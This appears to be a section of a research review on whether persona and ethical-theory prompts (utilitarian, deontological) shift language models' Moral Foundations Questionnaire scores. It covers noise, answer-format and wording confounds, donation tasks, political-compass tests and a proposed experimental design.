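A model may also answer the questionnaire without responding to its content. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version to six small models and used its two unscored items as an attention check. Three models failed. Their average scores were close to those of Norwegian respondents only because their answers were flat or clustered near the middle of the scale regardless of the item. Two of the three also gave answers that barely changed when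 they were assigned opposite moral personas. Huang and colleagues report no attention check, so inattention remains a possible explanation for Claude's results too.

Costa and colleagues found that newer Claude models were the most robust of the families they tested. They define robustness as how steady a model's ratings are, and they measure separately how far personas move its scores. Their finding therefore doesn't settle why Claude 3 Haiku's scores stayed the same.

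### The political prompts behind the method

Abdulhai and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model. They used one-sentence instructions such as "You are politically liberal".

The table gives the total distance across the five foundations between DaVinci2 and groups of people who described their own politics. A smaller number means a closer match. The first number in each cell is the distance with no political prompt, and the second is the distance with the prompt that matches the group.

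| Human sample | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internet users | 4.03 → 2.53 | 1.48 → 1.48 | 1.23 → 2.44 |
| American students | 4.83 → 2.60 | 2.98 → 1.88 | 2.57 → 2.90 |
| South Korean students | 3.53 → 1.63 | 2.88 → 1.58 | 2.57 → 2.97 |

In every sample, the liberal prompt moved the model's answers closer to those of liberals, but the conservative prompt moved them further from those of conservatives. This was mainly because the model gave Fairness much less weight when told to be conservative, while human conservatives still rate it highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

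An ethical framing prompt could produce a caricature in the same way. A model might respond to "utilitarian" with exaggerated coldness, or to "deontological" with blind obedience. Huang and colleagues had no human profiles to check against, so a large shift in GPT-4o's scores could be faithful or exaggerated.

The effect of the political prompts also depended heavily on the model. DaVinci2 adapted to the politics in its prompt, but PaLM and the other three versions of GPT-3 did not. Huang and colleagues found similar differences between models, so it is risky to generalize from three models.

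Abdulhai and colleagues then tried to raise one foundation at a time. They wrote several short prompts for each, ran the questionnaire and kept the prompt that raised the foundation most relative to the other foundations. "You believe in traditional roles" worked best for Authority. For Purity, the best prompt was "You believe that some people are more important than others", which did better than "You believe in purity".

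If a sentence about unequal importance can raise Purity more than a sentence about purity does, a researcher who tests only one wording per theory can't assume that a utilitarian prompt changes the scores through the idea of utilitarianism. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would show whether the theory or the particular wording causes the effect. Abdulhai and colleagues also found no prompt that raised Fairness without raising Care, so at least for DaVinci2 the five scores were not independent.

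### Did the prompts change what the model gave to charity?

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues also tested their prompts on a second task, in which DaVinci2 had to decide how much to give to the charity Save the Children. They started the conversation with one of the moral or political prompts and then played a fundraiser, taking some of their lines from an existing set of donation dialogues. If the model expressed willingness to give, they offered it a choice of \$10, \$20, \$50, \$100 or \$250. They calculated the average donation by weighting each amount by the probability that the model would choose it. According to their description of the method, they did this 20 times for each prompt.

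| Purpose of the prompt | Wording | Average donation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | \$92.66 | ± 15.17 |
| Raise Care | You do not like to cause harm. | \$88.09 | ± 34.64 |
| Raise Fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | \$108.07 | ± 17.15 |
| Raise Loyalty | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | \$144.87 | ± 6.35 |
| Raise Authority | You believe in traditional roles. | \$97.71 | ± 35.91 |
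| Raise Purity | You believe that some people are more important than others. | \$112.45 | ± 14.91 |
| Political | You are politically liberal. | \$95.86 | ± 7.61 |
| Political | You are politically moderate. | \$79.36 | ± 10.43 |
| Political | You are politically conservative. | \$23.93 | ± 50.81 |

Some of these differences are too large to be due to chance. The Loyalty prompt raised the average donation by \$52 and had the smallest spread. The conservative prompt lowered it by \$69, mostly because the model often refused to give anything. Abdulhai and colleagues report refusals in 7 of 10 runs, which doesn't match the 20 runs they describe in their method.

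The prompts therefore affected a task that shares no wording with the questionnaire. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaire scores correlate with behavior on other tasks, but the individual donation amounts make that hard to accept. The prompt that raised Care most should, if anything, have increased donations to a children's charity, yet the average donation was \$4.57 lower than with no prompt, a difference well within the spread. The prompts that raised Loyalty and Authority, both typical conservative concerns, led to much larger donations than the conservative prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat contradictory.

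The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. A person can follow "You do not like to cause harm" without giving away money. "You would sacrifice yourself for your country" describes someone willing to give up a great deal, and a model could apply that willingness to a donation without changing how it weighs loyalty. Because the same sentence preceded both tasks, it could have affected each separately.

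A utilitarian prompt would have made the donation task a clearer test, since an act utilitarian has an obvious reason to give generously to a charity that does a lot of good. If a model's questionnaire answers shifted as the theory implies and it also gave more, that would be better evidence of a stable value than either result alone. Huang and colleagues didn't pair their ethical framing prompts with a donation task.

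### What researchers have tried with newer models

Later studies have changed the prompts, the models or the survey, but none appears to combine the three theories with the MFQ. *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment* (2024) uses persona prompts to extend Abdulhai and colleagues' work to models whose weights anyone can download. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (2025) covers political ideologies and role-play. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* reverses the experiment. It conditions a model with MFQ items and utilitarian and deontological material, then measures the model's political position.

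Andersen and Dichas's study is the closest to a newer version of the test. One of their personas cares about preventing suffering, protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly. The other values loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and preserving tradition. These personas describe the individualizing and binding foundations almost directly, so a model can match its ratings to them without deriving what any ethical theory implies.

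For each model, Andersen and Dichas compared the two groups of foundations under the two personas. The table shows their results converted to the 0 to 5 scale and averaged over the two groups.

| Model | Attention check at baseline | Average shift between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | passed | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | passed | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | passed only with the usual scale order | 1.7 |
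| NorMistral 11B | failed | about 1.0 |
| NorMistral 7B | failed | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | failed | 0.03 |

A shift of 1.7 to 2.7 points is very large on a scale of this length, so prompts that spell out the relevant concerns can still move the scores of some recent models a long way. Models that fail the attention check are more likely to shift only slightly, but this isn't guaranteed. Andersen and Dichas say that prompts can't move such models at all, but their own figure for NorMistral 11B contradicts this.

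Their results for Qwen3 8B suggest that a baseline without a prompt can be unreliable. When they reversed the answer scale, the model had only about a 30% chance of passing the attention check without a persona, but about a 98% chance with one that described an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent. The persona had changed whether the model followed the answer labels, as well as its foundation scores. Part of the change in Mistral's scores in Huang and colleagues' experiment could have a similar cause, since any instruction might make a small model answer more coherently than it does with none.

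Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) covered all three theories in one experiment, but used training where Huang and colleagues had used prompts. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, they wrote a set of principles for each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and used them to revise a model's answers to harmful requests. They then trained copies of Mistral 7B on the revised answers and tested whether each copy endorsed statements typical of the different theories.

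The copies expressed the expected views. For example, one trained on consequentialist answers to a narrow range of harmful requests agreed significantly more with consequentialist than with deontological statements. So a small model of the same family as the one Huang and colleagues used can express a difference between the theories. But Del Pinal and colleagues changed the model's weights, and many of their test statements directly describe a theory, such as one about a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences, whereas answering the questionnaire requires working out what the theory implies for patriotism or chastity. Del Pinal and colleagues also used Kantian deontological principles, which avoid the ambiguity of "norms".

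The direct evidence on the three theories and the questionnaire comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B Instruct, which newer models have superseded. Repeating the test would not take many requests. Three wordings for each theory, two neutral control prompts and a baseline make 12 conditions. Asking each of the 30 items ten times per condition would take 3,600 requests per model. Costa and colleagues made more than eight times as many per model in their persona experiment.

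## Are the shifts larger than the effects of chance, wording and answer format?

Persona prompts shift questionnaire ratings by more than chance in all 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for prompts that name an ethical theory. Wording and answer format may be bigger problems than chance, because rewording a question or reversing the rating scale can change a model's answers nearly as much as a prompt naming an ethical theory would be expected to.

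### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues separate the chance differences between repeated answers from the differences that personas cause.

For each persona $p$ and item $q$, they take the standard deviation $\sigma_{pq}$ of the model's ten ratings. They average it over the 100 personas and 30 items and define robustness as the inverse of that average:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{100 \times 30}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}.$$

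For susceptibility, they start from the mean rating $\mu_{pq}$ that each persona gives an item. They calculate how widely the 100 means spread around their own average $\bar\mu_q$, then average that spread over the items:

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}.$$

Susceptibility is in rating points, so a value of 0.75 means that changing the persona typically moves an item's rating about three quarters of a point from its average. The table inverts robustness for eight of the models so that it can be compared with susceptibility. The last column gives the spread between personas divided by the spread under a fixed persona.

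| Model | Robustness | Spread under a fixed persona | Susceptibility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 3 |
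| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2 |

Even for DeepSeek V3, the least robust of the 15 models, ratings vary more than twice as much between personas as within one persona.

Costa and colleagues call Llama 4 Scout the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. The models' susceptibility scores are 0.667 and 0.663, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so they are effectively tied.

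Across the 15 models, robustness and susceptibility have a correlation of -0.03. The Claude models are by far the steadiest, but their susceptibility is near the middle of the range. Getting the same rating ten times in a row is therefore almost no evidence about whether a prompt would change it.

Costa and colleagues also infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to behave as they want. Model family accounts for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size makes no clear difference. Susceptibility varies much less and shows no clear family pattern, so they attribute it to pre-training, in which models learn to predict text from large, overlapping collections.

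This is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Models in one family usually share much of their training text and design as well as their post-training. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. That result was not statistically significant, but with 15 models in six families, only a strong pattern would have reached significance. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would test both claims directly.

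The personas do not represent ethical theories, but some of them change the scores substantially. Averaged over the models, one persona raised Authority from 2.55 to 4.58 and Purity from 1.95 to 4.40, while another lowered Care from 4.11 to 2.91. Costa and colleagues picked these examples because the shifts were large. Personas affected the binding foundations more, with an average susceptibility of about 0.91 for those items and 0.59 for the Care and Fairness items. A shift in Purity or Authority under a utilitarian prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has applied utilitarianism, since many personas unrelated to it also shift those foundations.

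Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline profile looks odd. Without a persona, it scored exactly 2.00 on Care, Loyalty and Authority, with no reported error, while no other model scored below 3.50 on Care. Costa and colleagues asked only the 30 scored items, with no attention check to show whether the model was rating the content or giving a noncommittal answer. Its ratings varied normally once it had a persona, so any problem may lie in the baseline.

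### How large can a chance difference be?

Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30 per item, about the level of Grok 4 Fast, and a researcher runs the questionnaire once at baseline and once with an ethical framing prompt. The calculation that gave a threshold of 0.8 points for a single run of GPT-3 gives a much lower one here. If the six items of a foundation vary independently, the two scores must differ by about

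$$1.96 \times 0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{6}} \approx 0.34$$

to exceed chance at the 95% level.

Averaging ten runs per condition would reduce this threshold to about 0.11. For a model as steady as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the threshold would be about 0.01 even with a single run, so chance is hardly a concern.

These thresholds hold only if the items vary independently. If all six ratings rose and fell together, the threshold for the noisier model would be 0.83 instead of 0.34. A researcher who tests three theories on five foundations makes 15 comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the 0.34 threshold to about 0.51.

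Costa and colleagues tested robustness at a temperature of 0.1 and found that it falls quickly as the temperature rises. An application that uses a higher setting will therefore produce more chance variation than they measured.

A prompt can also change how noisy a model's answers are. In *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment*, Münker gave the questionnaire to seven downloadable models without a persona and with a short description of someone who was "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative. The average variance of the answers was 0.150 without a persona, 0.184 with the liberal persona, 0.237 with the conservative one and 0.372 with the moderate one. Qwen 72B's variance changed most, from 0.108 without a persona to 1.122 with the moderate one.

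Measuring Qwen's noise only at baseline gives a threshold of 0.37 for a single run per condition. Including the extra noise under the moderate persona raises it to 0.89. For Mistral 7B, which had a variance of 0.259 at baseline and 0.665 under the conservative persona, the threshold would be 0.77. A model of the same size from the same developer varied most under Huang and colleagues' ethical framing prompts.

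### Reversing the rating scale

Andersen and Dichas removed sampling noise from their Norwegian experiment by reading the probabilities of the six possible digits directly, but their results still varied.

Andersen and Dichas compared six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with a reference group of 1,282 Norwegians. They asked each item in a new conversation and ended the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". Without that word, NorMistral 7B almost always chose 1.

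To pass the attention check, a model had to rate being good at math as mostly irrelevant to right and wrong, and agree that doing good is better than doing bad. About 92% of the human respondents passed, so Andersen and Dichas required a model to pass with at least that probability. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement or relevance instead of the weakest, and converted the answers back before scoring.

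Someone who reads the labels should give the same answers whichever way the scale is numbered. Gemma 4 passed the attention check in both directions, but its published averages imply that reversing the numbers lowered its Care score from 4.78 to about 4.22 and its Fairness score from 4.78 to about 4.32. The drop in Care is almost 0.6 points, compared with the drop of about 0.8 expected if a typical model began to answer as a consistent act utilitarian.

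Using the same scale direction in both conditions solves part of the problem. Write $b$ for the error that the answer format adds to a score, $s$ for the ethical framing prompt and $\varnothing$ for the baseline. The observed effect on foundation $f$ is then

$$[F_f(s) - F_f(\varnothing)] + [b(s) - b(\varnothing)].$$

If the answer format adds the same error to the scores with and without the ethics prompt, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but if the prompt changes how the model uses the rating scale, some error remains and looks like a moral shift.

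For example, Qwen3 8B followed the reversed scale much better when it played an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent. The persona text said that this person answers honestly and attentively. That sentence alone may have caused the improvement, and Andersen and Dichas did not test the persona without it.

The respondent persona also brought the models' profiles closer to the Norwegian average. Andersen and Dichas measured this with a squared distance that gives less weight to differences that are common among people. The persona reduced this distance by 44% for Gemma 4 and 62% for Qwen3 14B, averaged over both scale directions. But reversing the scale's digits without a persona reduced it by 48% and 51%, so the persona result doesn't by itself show that the models have an idea of how Norwegians think.

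Gemma 4's scores shifted by an average of 2.7 points between the opposed moral personas, almost five times the effect of scale direction on its Care score. Format alone can't explain a shift that large.

Andersen and Dichas ran each condition once. Because they read the answer probabilities, repeating an identical request would have added nothing. However, they used only one wording for each persona. They compared four versions of the cue before the answer on two models, both of which had failed the attention check. The ranking of the foundations was similar across the versions, but the scores changed. One of the models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, ranked the foundations almost identically every time and hardly responded to the moral personas, so a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model is responding to the content of the items.

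They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal states directly. They ran two opposing sentences through the model, subtracted one set of internal states from the other at layer 15, and added five times the resulting vector while the model answered. A vector meant to increase Loyalty raised Gemma 4's Loyalty score by 0.95 points, but it also raised Authority by 1.4 and Purity by almost 1.0. Subtracting the vector should have lowered Loyalty but raised it by 0.17. In the two Qwen3 models, the loyalty vector made all five foundation scores nearly identical.

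Andersen and Dichas failed to move one foundation at a time, but they tested only one layer, built each vector from a single pair of sentences, and chose the vector's strength by experimenting on NorMistral 7B, which had failed the attention check. A better method might work. Adding the vector would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only Gemma's Loyalty score, which is a good reason to report all five scores for prompts as well.

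### Small changes in wording

Studies of moral dilemmas show more clearly how much wording can matter, although their questions differ from the questionnaire's. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian than a model that reasons before answering. The original prompt relied on the model already knowing the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley from several people to one. It included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. Himmelreich tried three other versions and ran each one 100 times.

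| Version | GPT-4o, lever | GPT-4o, footbridge | GPT-4o mini, lever | GPT-4o mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Scenario described in full | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that approved of sacrificing one person. With the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training triggered by a request for advice. Most of the jump to 99% or 100% came from these responses disappearing, but the model had also answered "no" 17% of the time, and almost all of those answers disappeared too.

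The last version arguably asks a different question, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. This might explain why GPT-4o mini went from rejecting the footbridge sacrifice to approving it. But the version that describes the scenario in full keeps the question "Should I…?", and GPT-4o still went from 14% to 100% on the lever case. GPT-4o's answers on the footbridge case were the same in all four versions, so not every moral answer is this sensitive to wording.

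GPT-4o mini's perfect scores on the lever case may not reflect moral judgments either. When Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in another version, the model still answered "yes". If an ethical framing prompt left such answers unchanged, we would learn little about how firmly the model holds a moral view.

Answers also changed over time. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of 1,000 responses on March 5, 2026, and in 14% of 100 responses to the same prompt nine days later, although the model version had not changed. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the service around the model. If a researcher collected baseline scores one week and utilitarian scores the next, a change like this could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

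The order and labels of the answer options can matter just as much. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They presented each dilemma in several formats and counted how often a model chose a different outcome than it had in the original format.

| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
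|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two outcomes swap places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The two labels swap places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Bars separate the instruction from the cases | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. But sampling alone can't explain why swapping the outcomes changed 78% of Mistral's answers while adding bars changed only 12%. The largest model's answers usually changed the least. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the same method can still be used to find such effects.

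The replication also revealed a flaw in the original experiment. The option that saved more people was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor saving more lives, as a utilitarian would. Balancing the order of the options removes this problem, and reversing the rating scale does the same for the questionnaire.

### Labels and life stories

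The wording of the ethical instruction needs the same scrutiny as the wording of the questions. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted GPT-4o to represent several ethical positions in classroom discussions. In early trials, a bare instruction such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often led to vague answers. They replaced it with a character, a philosophy student with a background in political science who stresses duties and worst-case scenarios. This made the answers more specific but also introduced traits unrelated to deontology. They observed these differences informally and report no counts.

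*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* compares the effects of giving a model a political label and giving it a character to play. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues asked versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Vicuna to answer from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative, and separately to play people whose life stories were typical of each group in American surveys. One of the conservative characters was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in Iowa. The next table shows how far the average scores moved from the baseline.

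| Foundation | Liberal label | Conservative label | Conservative life stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.04 | +0.07 | -0.17 |
| Fairness | -0.20 | -0.34 | -0.68 |
| Loyalty | -0.76 | +0.13 | +0.47 |
| Authority | -1.59 | -0.04 | +0.90 |
| Purity | -1.67 | -0.16 | +0.73 |

The word "conservative" hardly changed the scores, apart from a small drop in Fairness. The life stories raised Authority by 0.90 points and Purity by 0.73, which put both about 1.4 points above the averages of real conservatives. So two reasonable ways of asking for a conservative gave quite different profiles, and the more detailed one was less accurate. The word "utilitarian" and a description of a utilitarian's life could give equally different results.

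Without a political instruction, the models agreed more strongly than people did with statements from all five foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that models may tend to agree with survey statements, or that the detailed instructions in the prompts had this effect. A general tendency to agree would leave a prompt more room to lower scores than to raise them, which may be one reason the liberal label seemed to have a much larger effect than the conservative one. They used agreement statements from a 2009 study, not the 30-item questionnaire, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from Costa and colleagues.

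### Is there anything behind the score?

Suppose a shift survives every change of wording and format. It still might not be a shift in moral concerns. Psychologists treat most traits as latent variables, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from behavior that the trait is supposed to cause. On this view, a person's concern about suffering influences all six Care ratings, and the average of the ratings is an estimate of that concern. In symbols, the rating of item $q$ is

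$$y_q = a_q + \lambda_q C + e_q,$$

where $C$ is the person's level of concern, $a_q$ is the item's usual rating, $\lambda_q$ is how strongly the concern affects it, and $e_q$ is everything else.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg warn in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) that surveys written for people may not measure the same traits in language models. If a model has nothing that corresponds to $C$, a researcher can still average its six ratings, but the average doesn't estimate anything. Andersen and Dichas regard Qwen3 8B as an example because, on the reversed scale, it engaged with the questions only when prompted to play a survey respondent.

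One sign of a common cause is that ratings rise and fall together. Among the Norwegian respondents, Care and Fairness scores correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Andersen and Dichas couldn't check for this pattern in the models because they had asked each item in a separate conversation. A model could match the human average on every foundation without showing these correlations.

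The best reply is that the experiment doesn't require the model to have a humanlike trait. Peereboom and colleagues themselves see value in a "machine behaviourist" approach, which studies what a system does without first explaining its internal processes. Here, a foundation score summarizes how a model tends to rate six items. If a prompt reliably changes that tendency, the change is real whatever caused it. If the new score also predicted how the model handles suffering in other tasks, it would be useful even if the model had no single concern for suffering.

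This reply is convincing about the ratings, but it does not justify claiming that a prompt has changed a model's concern about harm, because five of the six Care ratings might have stayed the same. Costa and colleagues have published the ratings for every item and persona, so researchers could treat the 100 personas as 100 respondents and check whether the six Care items vary together. Even a clear pattern would need careful interpretation, since a model may have learned from its training text which opinions people tend to hold together.

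### The design of a sound test

A better test of ethical framing prompts would use many wordings. Suppose three versions of a utilitarian prompt change the Care score by -0.9, -0.2 and -0.1 points compared with a neutral prompt. The average is -0.4, but with three versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about -1.5 to +0.7. Repeating the same three prompts more times would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between wordings. With ten versions that had the same average and spread, the interval would run from about -0.7 to -0.1. Three wordings per theory are enough for a quick repeat of Huang and colleagues' experiment but not for a general claim about utilitarian prompts.

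The conditions could be:

- Ten wordings for each theory. Some would only name the theory, and others would explain it without the name, so that researchers could separate the effects of the label and the explanation. The deontological versions would specify Kantian duties or social norms.
- Ten neutral control prompts of similar length with no moral content, such as "You are a careful AI assistant. You read each question closely before you answer."
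- Ten general ethical instructions, such as "You are an ethical AI assistant. You try to do what is right."
- A baseline with no prompt.

The neutral and general prompts would show how much of a shift is specific to the theory.

That makes 51 conditions. Each would include all 32 items, with the two unscored ones as an attention check. Each item would need its own request, because when Andersen and Dichas put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, only Gemma 4 gave usable answers in both scale directions, and it still skipped some items. With both scale directions and three repeats, the test would take $51 \times 32 \times 2 \times 3 = 9{,}792$ requests per model. Repeating it on another day would bring the total to 19,584, still about a third fewer than Costa and colleagues made per model. Sending the requests in random order would keep a change in the service from affecting only one condition.

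Researchers also need to count refusals and failed attention checks separately for each prompt and scale direction. If a model refuses to rate chastity at baseline but rates it under the utilitarian prompt, its Purity score will change because more items count towards it. Excluding every model that refuses would avoid this, but would also hide the prompt's effect on whether models answer.

Researchers should write down their predictions for each item before collecting data. If a utilitarian prompt lowered Care by half a point only because the model stopped agreeing that killing can never be right, that would fit act utilitarianism well. If all six ratings fell by half a point, including the one for emotional suffering, the model might just be answering less emphatically.

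## Do the prompts also change moral judgments and actions outside the questionnaire?

Ethical framing prompts change the choices that models make in moral dilemmas, and in one simulation they changed how often a model took harmful actions. But some of the changes seem to depend on particular words in the prompts, and the same utilitarian prompt made harmful actions more common in one version of the simulation and less common in another. None of these experiments measured foundation scores under the same prompts, so their results can't show whether those scores change along with the models' choices and actions.

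### Do questionnaire answers match concrete judgments?

People who rate a concern highly on the questionnaire also tend to condemn acts that violate it. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the same is true of language models.

Nunes and colleagues compared the questionnaire with 68 Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of acts that each violate a single foundation. Psychologists had validated these vignettes in both the United States and Brazil. In one Fairness vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam. In another, an athlete takes a shortcut to win a marathon. Respondents rate how wrong each act is, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong).

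"Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?" compares models' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire with their judgments of vignettes about specific moral violations. It counts a conflict between the two as hypocrisy, such as saying that unfairness is highly relevant to right and wrong but seeing nothing wrong with cheating in an exam. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each survey compared with people, but their judgments of the vignettes contradicted the values in their questionnaire answers. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 didn't produce valid answers.

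Although "hypocrisy" suggests pretense, Nunes and colleagues concede that deception is probably not a good description of what happens in a model. The same mismatch can arise without deception, for example if a model gives the foundations very different scores but calls every act in the vignettes very wrong.

Both models are now several generations old, and the comparison covered their ordinary answers, not their answers under an ethical theory. To assess a prompt's effect, we need to know whether it changes the results of both surveys in the same way. Suppose a model has a Purity score of 2 but rates a harmless, disgusting act as 4 out of 5 for wrongness. If a utilitarian prompt lowers the Purity score to 1 and the wrongness rating to 3, the results still suggest different levels of concern for purity, but the prompt has had the same effect on both. Conversely, a model's results can match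 at baseline, and the prompt can then change only one of them.

### Following an instruction and holding a value

Even if the changes match across tasks, the model could be applying the prompt to each task separately, as may have happened with the donations in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. Whether a model has one disposition or applies an instruction many times doesn't matter for tasks that someone has tested, as long as it behaves as instructed. It does matter for untested tasks, especially those where the wording of the prompt gives no direct answer or another instruction conflicts with it. If the model has acquired something like a general concern for well-being, its behavior on those tasks should be predictable from the theory, whereas if it's matching words, its behavior depends on which words happen to fit.

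A researcher could look for a common disposition by comparing many wordings of the same theory. Suppose ten utilitarian prompts lower the Loyalty score by different amounts and also make a model favor its own group less in a separate task. If the prompts that lower the score most also reduce the favoritism most, the two changes are probably related. With ten prompts, the correlation between the two effects would need to be about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

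Some prompts may move every answer further just because they are more forceful. To rule this out, a researcher would need to show that equally forceful prompts for a rival theory don't produce the same changes.

### Political positions under a named theory

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* used the Political Compass Test to measure whether assigning moral views to a model affects its politics. The test has 62 propositions about subjects such as economic policy and religion. The answers place a respondent on an economic axis from -10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social axis from -10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). The 12 models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and nine downloadable models with at most 14 billion parameters.

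The researchers assigned the views in two ways. In the first, they gave the model six moral questions with answers filled in and told it that these answers characterized its own moral orientation. For utilitarianism, the questions were dilemmas based on historical events. In one, a sailor in 1841 considers throwing ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat so that the other 31 have a good chance of rescue. In the second method, the researchers only told the model that it was a person who strongly endorsed or rejected the value in question.

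The reported shifts are the difference between endorsing a view and rejecting it. If $P$ is a model's position and $\varnothing$ stands for the baseline, the shift is

$$P(\text{endorse}) - P(\text{reject}) = [P(\text{endorse}) - P(\varnothing)] + [P(\varnothing) - P(\text{reject})].$$

Only the first bracket measures the effect of an ethical framing prompt. If the two brackets were equal, that effect would be half the reported shift. It could also be close to zero, if the models already answered much like utilitarians and changed their answers only when told to reject the theory.

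The researchers measured how far the models agreed on a direction by representing each model's shift as an arrow of length 1 and calculating the length of the average arrow. The result is 1 if every arrow points the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. The table gives the average shift (economic, then social) and the agreement for each method.

| Value | Shift, answered questions | Agreement | Shift, statement only | Agreement |
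|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2.35, 1.95 | 0.75 | 1.29, 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Deontology | -1.49, -0.68 | 0.36 | -2.15, 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Care | -5.76, -3.67 | 0.57 | -7.26, -5.47 | 0.74 |
| Fairness | -6.52, -3.89 | 0.61 | -6.54, -4.26 | 0.67 |
| Loyalty | 1.81, 5.36 | 0.63 | 1.02, 8.61 | 0.94 |
| Authority | 2.90, 6.80 | 0.87 | 2.91, 9.12 | 0.96 |
| Purity | 0.61, 4.83 | 0.58 | 0.76, 7.17 | 0.82 |

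If twelve arrows pointed in random directions, their agreement would average about 0.26 and exceed 0.5 only about one time in 20. So when the prompt only stated that the model endorsed or rejected utilitarianism, the models agreed no more than random arrows would. Neither deontology result is clearly better than chance. The true one-in-20 threshold is probably higher than 0.5, because several of the models belong to the same families and aren't independent.

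The word "utilitarianism" did affect the models, though. They moved an average of 3.31 points under the statement, almost as far as the 3.67 points under the answered dilemmas, but in different directions. Eleven of the 12 models moved to the economic right with the dilemmas and the other didn't move on that axis, whereas at most seven moved to the right with the statement.

Naming a value sometimes avoids this failure. Naming a moral foundation produced agreement of 0.67 to 0.96, higher in every case than answered questionnaire items produced. But "authority" is close in meaning to one end of the social axis, whereas a model has to infer what utilitarianism implies for taxes or religious education.

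It's also debatable whether the low agreement is a failure. Two utilitarians who disagree about whether markets make people better off will disagree about economic policy, even if both understand their theory correctly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives an act utilitarian much less freedom because the theory settles most of the items, so models that differ in their politics might still report similar foundation scores. Still, the result suggests that different models may not draw the same conclusions from "You are a utilitarian", and that findings from one model may not generalize to the rest. Huang and colleagues' prompts, which add a one-sentence explanation to the label, fall between the two methods.

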